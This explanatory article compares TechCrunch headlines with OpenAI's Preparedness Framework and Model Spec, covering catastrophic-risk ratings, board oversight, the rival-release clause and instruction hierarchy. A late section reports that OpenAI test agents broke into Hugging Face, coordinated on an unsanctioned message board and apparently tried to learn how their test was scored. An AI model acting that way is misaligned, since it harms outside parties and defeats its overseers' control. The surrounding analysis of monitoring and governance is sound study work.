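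Their own solution changes the model's internal calculations. As a model processes a text, it computes long lists of numbers that represent what the text is about. Karvonen and Marks used the prompts from Anthropic's 2023 study to measure how these numbers differ, on average, between texts about Black and white people and between texts about men and women. They then moved the numbers to the midpoint between the groups whenever the model assessed a candidate. In four openly available models, this kept the average gap in interview rates below 2.5 percentage points and lowered scores on a test of general knowledge by between 0.1 and 3.7 points. The method requires access to a model's internal numbers, which companies that rent Claude or GPT do not have. Their practical choices are still to redact the application or to tell the model in the prompt not to discriminate.

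## Coldewey's reports on OpenAI's safety rules, December 2023 to May 2024

Coldewey also wrote two TechCrunch reports on the rules OpenAI sets for its own models, "OpenAI buffs safety team and gives board veto power on risky AI" (December 2023) and "OpenAI offers a peek behind the curtain of its AI's secret instructions" (May 2024). This account compares only their headlines with OpenAI's documents.

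### The Preparedness Framework

The first headline is about the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for rating dangerous capabilities and deciding whether it may develop or release a model. The *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) covers catastrophic risks, meaning those that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or kill or severely harm many people. OpenAI rates each model low, medium, high or critical in four categories. The table summarises the top two levels, which OpenAI admitted were "speculative".

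| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Develops valuable attacks on well-defended systems without human help | Does this for all software, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | Helps someone with basic training create a known threat | Helps anyone do so, or helps an expert create a highly dangerous new one |
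| Persuasion | Is as persuasive as someone who can change a whole country's mind | Can convince almost anyone to act against their own interest |
| Autonomy | Does open-ended AI research that is a significant step towards improving itself | Survives and copies itself outside OpenAI's control, or does AI research with no human help |

Every model gets two ratings in each category. Staff test it without safeguards for the first rating, including versions they have trained for the misuse in question, and with safeguards for the second. OpenAI may release a model only if its second rating is medium or lower in every category, and may develop it further only if that rating is high or lower.

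Suppose a new model can break into a fully updated phone without help, which makes it high in cybersecurity, and is medium in everything else. That one high rating blocks its release. OpenAI must also tighten security so that nobody can steal the model, but it may keep training it. Engineers then teach the model to refuse requests for attacks and offer the full version only to vetted security firms. If the model can now do no more for testers than save them a lot of time on routine hacking tasks, its rating with these safeguards falls to medium and OpenAI may release it. If testers can still get around the refusals, the model stays inside the company. If a later version remained critical despite its safeguards, OpenAI could develop it further only to make it safer.

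The Preparedness team runs the tests and reports every month. The Safety Advisory Group, whose members the company's leadership appoints, reviews the evidence and recommends what to do. The chief executive or a delegate makes these decisions and can do so without consulting the advisory group. The board of directors receives the documents and may reverse a decision or order a different course.

### How far "veto power" is accurate

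In the example, suppose the advisory group thinks the safeguards are too weak and recommends holding the model back. The chief executive disagrees, accepts a rating of medium and approves the release. The framework allows this because leadership also has the final say on ratings. The directors can overrule the chief executive, but if they do nothing, the release goes ahead. OpenAI set no waiting period in which they had to consider it. They could still order the company to withdraw the model later, but that would not undo what users had already done with it.

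The board therefore has "veto power" in the sense that it can overrule the chief executive, but a risky model does not need the board's consent. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, thezvi complained that the structure had no veto points because it treated decisions to proceed and decisions to halt the same way. He wanted any potentially dangerous step to require approval from each of the Preparedness team, the advisory group, the leadership and the board. He compared the structure to the space shuttle Challenger, whose engineers could advise against the launch but not stop it.

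Other news outlets chose similar words. KION's *OpenAI says board has final say on safety of new AI models* is slightly more exact, because a final say does not imply that anyone has to ask for it. The headline of SiliconANGLE's *New OpenAI safety team will have power to block high-risk developments* (2023) wrongly gives the board's power to the safety team, although the article's first sentence gets this right. Coldewey's headline correctly gives the veto to the board and describes the safety team as strengthened, which is fair given its new duties.

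The word "gives" is more doubtful, because the board was already OpenAI's highest authority. A month earlier it had dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. But thezvi thought an explicit right to overrule was valuable because it gave directors an option short of firing the chief executive. He also asked how OpenAI would make sure directors felt able to use it.

### What outside readers praised and faulted

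Early reactions were mostly positive. Stein-Perlman, in *OpenAI: Preparedness framework* (2023), called the framework's publication "a good day for AI safety", but noted that the document was unfinished. thezvi liked the separate limits for development and release. He also welcomed the promise to repeat the tests whenever effective computing power doubled, since Anthropic had promised to do so only when it quadrupled. *OpenAI's Preparedness Framework: Praise & Recommendations*, however, argued that voluntary commitments by individual companies would not be enough and that governments should set rules for all of them.

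thezvi's main objection was that OpenAI could keep training a model with critical capabilities as long as its safeguards lowered the rating. The framework did require those safeguards to be ready by the time the model reached that level. But he argued that nobody knew whether the training itself was safe, so OpenAI should stop before further training could plausibly produce such a model.

He also doubted that a lower rating after safeguards always meant less danger. In OpenAI's sample scorecard, safeguards reduce a model's persuasion rating from medium to low, and political persuasion is one of the tests. If the model simply refuses political requests, it can still talk people into other things. This is a good criticism of the method as well as the example, and OpenAI later conceded much of it. In 2025, the company described rerunning the same capability tests on a model with safeguards as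 a "flawed approach".

### The 2025 version and its clause on rivals

Under its *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025), OpenAI rates what a model can do and then separately assesses whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The framework drops the low and medium levels. A model with high capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with critical capability needs them during development too.

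OpenAI also removed persuasion from the framework, saying it did not meet the new definition of severe harm, and left it to the Model Spec, its usage policies and its investigations of misuse. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European rules, has since partly brought persuasion back by covering "harmful manipulation", though it describes the company's approach to that risk as exploratory.

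The most controversial addition concerned rivals. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model that posed a "critical risk" if a competitor had already released a similar one. The clause itself is narrower. If another developer releases a system with high or critical capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own safeguards, but only if it

- has rigorously confirmed what the rival did,
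- judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk,
- announces the change publicly, and
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support that claim.

These conditions are better than nothing, but the second is weak. OpenAI itself judges whether it is met, and once one dangerous model is available, each further release can seem to add little risk. Every company could reason this way. How strict the last condition is depends on how careful the rival is. If the rival has no safeguards, almost any safeguard would meet it.

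In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, ailabwatch found the new version clearer and better than the old one, but "totally inadequate" on models that act against their developers' intentions. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi objected that the framework covered only specific dangers that OpenAI could name and measure in advance.

### Who can stop a release

The board's power to intervene changed more than once after Coldewey's report. In May 2024 OpenAI set up a Safety and Security Committee to advise the board. Morris (2024) reported in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* that Altman would lead it, weeks after dismantling an earlier safety team. This was odd because the board was supposed to check his decisions. In September 2024 a new committee without Altman replaced it. Engadget reported that the new committee would be able to delay a release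 until OpenAI had dealt with its safety concerns, which fits the term "veto power" better than the 2023 arrangement did.

The 2025 framework puts the committee in charge of oversight and keeps the board's right to reverse decisions. But it omits two useful promises from 2023, that the board would get a monthly report and would receive documents without having to ask. The directors can still demand information, but they may not know when to ask, and their right to reverse a decision is of little use if they hear about it too late.

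In September 2026 Paul Christiano joined the board and safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that oversees OpenAI's safety practices. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) notes that he led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and did foundational work on RLHF. In the Foundation's announcement, he called alignment "a difficult technical problem" and the committee's responsibility "more challenging than ever". His appointment gives the committee a member who can judge the technical evidence himself, which matters because OpenAI produces most of that evidence.

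The first headline's other claim, about a stronger safety team, is now in dispute. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI preparedness team* that the Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July. OpenAI denies this and says the team still exists.

### The break-in at Hugging Face and the first critical model

In July 2026 OpenAI agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. In August the independent evaluator METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, which found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

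The agents attacked another company during a test, so a veto over releases offers little protection against this kind of accident. thezvi's warning in 2023 that development itself might be unsafe now looks well founded. In October, METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* reported that OpenAI had not been monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when METR's three-week examination began. OpenAI has since said it monitors all such runs for its most capable models.

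In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the break-in and a forthcoming model called Astra as reasons for strengthening the company's safeguards at every stage of training. OpenAI said Astra had played no part in the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra. As the framework required, OpenAI had therefore slowed the model's development and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements.

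On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra was critical. The company released the model two days later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. It also says that OpenAI had significantly strengthened its protections against harmful cyber activity.

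OpenAI's 2023 rules barred the release of any model rated above medium after safeguards. Astra's "critical" rating describes its capability before safeguards, so it doesn't mean OpenAI broke this rule. The definition of critical has also changed. In 2023 the first test was whether a model could find and exploit flaws in "all software projects", which thezvi called too demanding, suggesting "a majority of" instead. The 2025 version requires only "many" well-defended critical systems. This lower threshold made it easier for a model like Astra to be rated critical and trigger the extra precautions.

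OpenAI's timing is easier to criticise. In 2025 it said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the critical level. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on 18 August that the rewriting was under way, 11 days after OpenAI had said that Astra might already have reached that level. She also reported that the new monitoring requires about 20% more computing.

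OpenAI did hold back another model that September, GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. This is evidence that OpenAI will sometimes accept a commercial cost for safety, but not that the board's veto works, because a chief executive can make the same decision without being overruled.

### The Model Spec and "secret instructions"

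The date and subject of the second headline fit the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI presented the first draft on 8 May 2024 in *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024). *Why ChatGPT Acts That Way*, a news digest's account of the document, also says that OpenAI "pulled back the curtain".

"Secret instructions" sounds more like a system prompt, the text that a developer gives a model before the user's conversation begins. For example, a bookshop that runs a chatbot on an OpenAI model might use a system prompt to limit it to discussing books. The model receives that text with every conversation, and the customer normally doesn't see it. The Model Spec applies earlier, during training. In the draft, OpenAI (2024) said it intended the document to guide researchers and the people who create data for RLHF. The aim was to train models to behave as it describes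 in any product they later run in.

When instructions conflict, the Spec determines which ones the chatbot should follow. If a customer asks the bookshop's chatbot for help with a tax return, which the system prompt rules out, the chatbot should decline because, under the Spec, "the developer message should take precedence" (quoted in Willison, 2024, *OpenAI Model Spec, May 2024 edition*). OpenAI later called this ranking of instructions from itself, developers and users the chain of command, and described it as the core of the Spec.

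The headline is only partly right. "A peek behind the curtain" is fair, because OpenAI took parts of the Spec from internal documents it had already used for RLHF, and the public had not seen those rules set out this way before. But "its AI's secret instructions" is misleading. OpenAI said it had not yet used the Spec in its published form, so its models were not running on these instructions in May 2024. The guidance was also mainly for people, and publishing it did not reveal the system prompts in OpenAI's products.

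The document was still useful. Interconnects' *OpenAI's Model (behavior) Spec, RLHF transparency, personalization questions* points out that outsiders could now tell whether strange behaviour in ChatGPT was intended or a side effect of training. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, thezvi thought it "pretty solid" for a first attempt, but wanted a clearer distinction between fixed rules and defaults that users or developers could change. OpenAI invited public comments for two weeks without saying whether or how it would use them.

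OpenAI has revised the Model Spec several times since. The February 2025 version put more emphasis on customisation and on the freedom to discuss ideas without arbitrary restrictions. In October 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It removed much of the detailed guidance on style because it thinks more capable models need to use judgment in situations that instructions don't cover. Models should still ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest sign of what people want, within limits that OpenAI sets.

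Like the constitution Anthropic rewrote for Claude in January, the new Spec relies less on rules and more on judgment, which makes it harder for outsiders to check.
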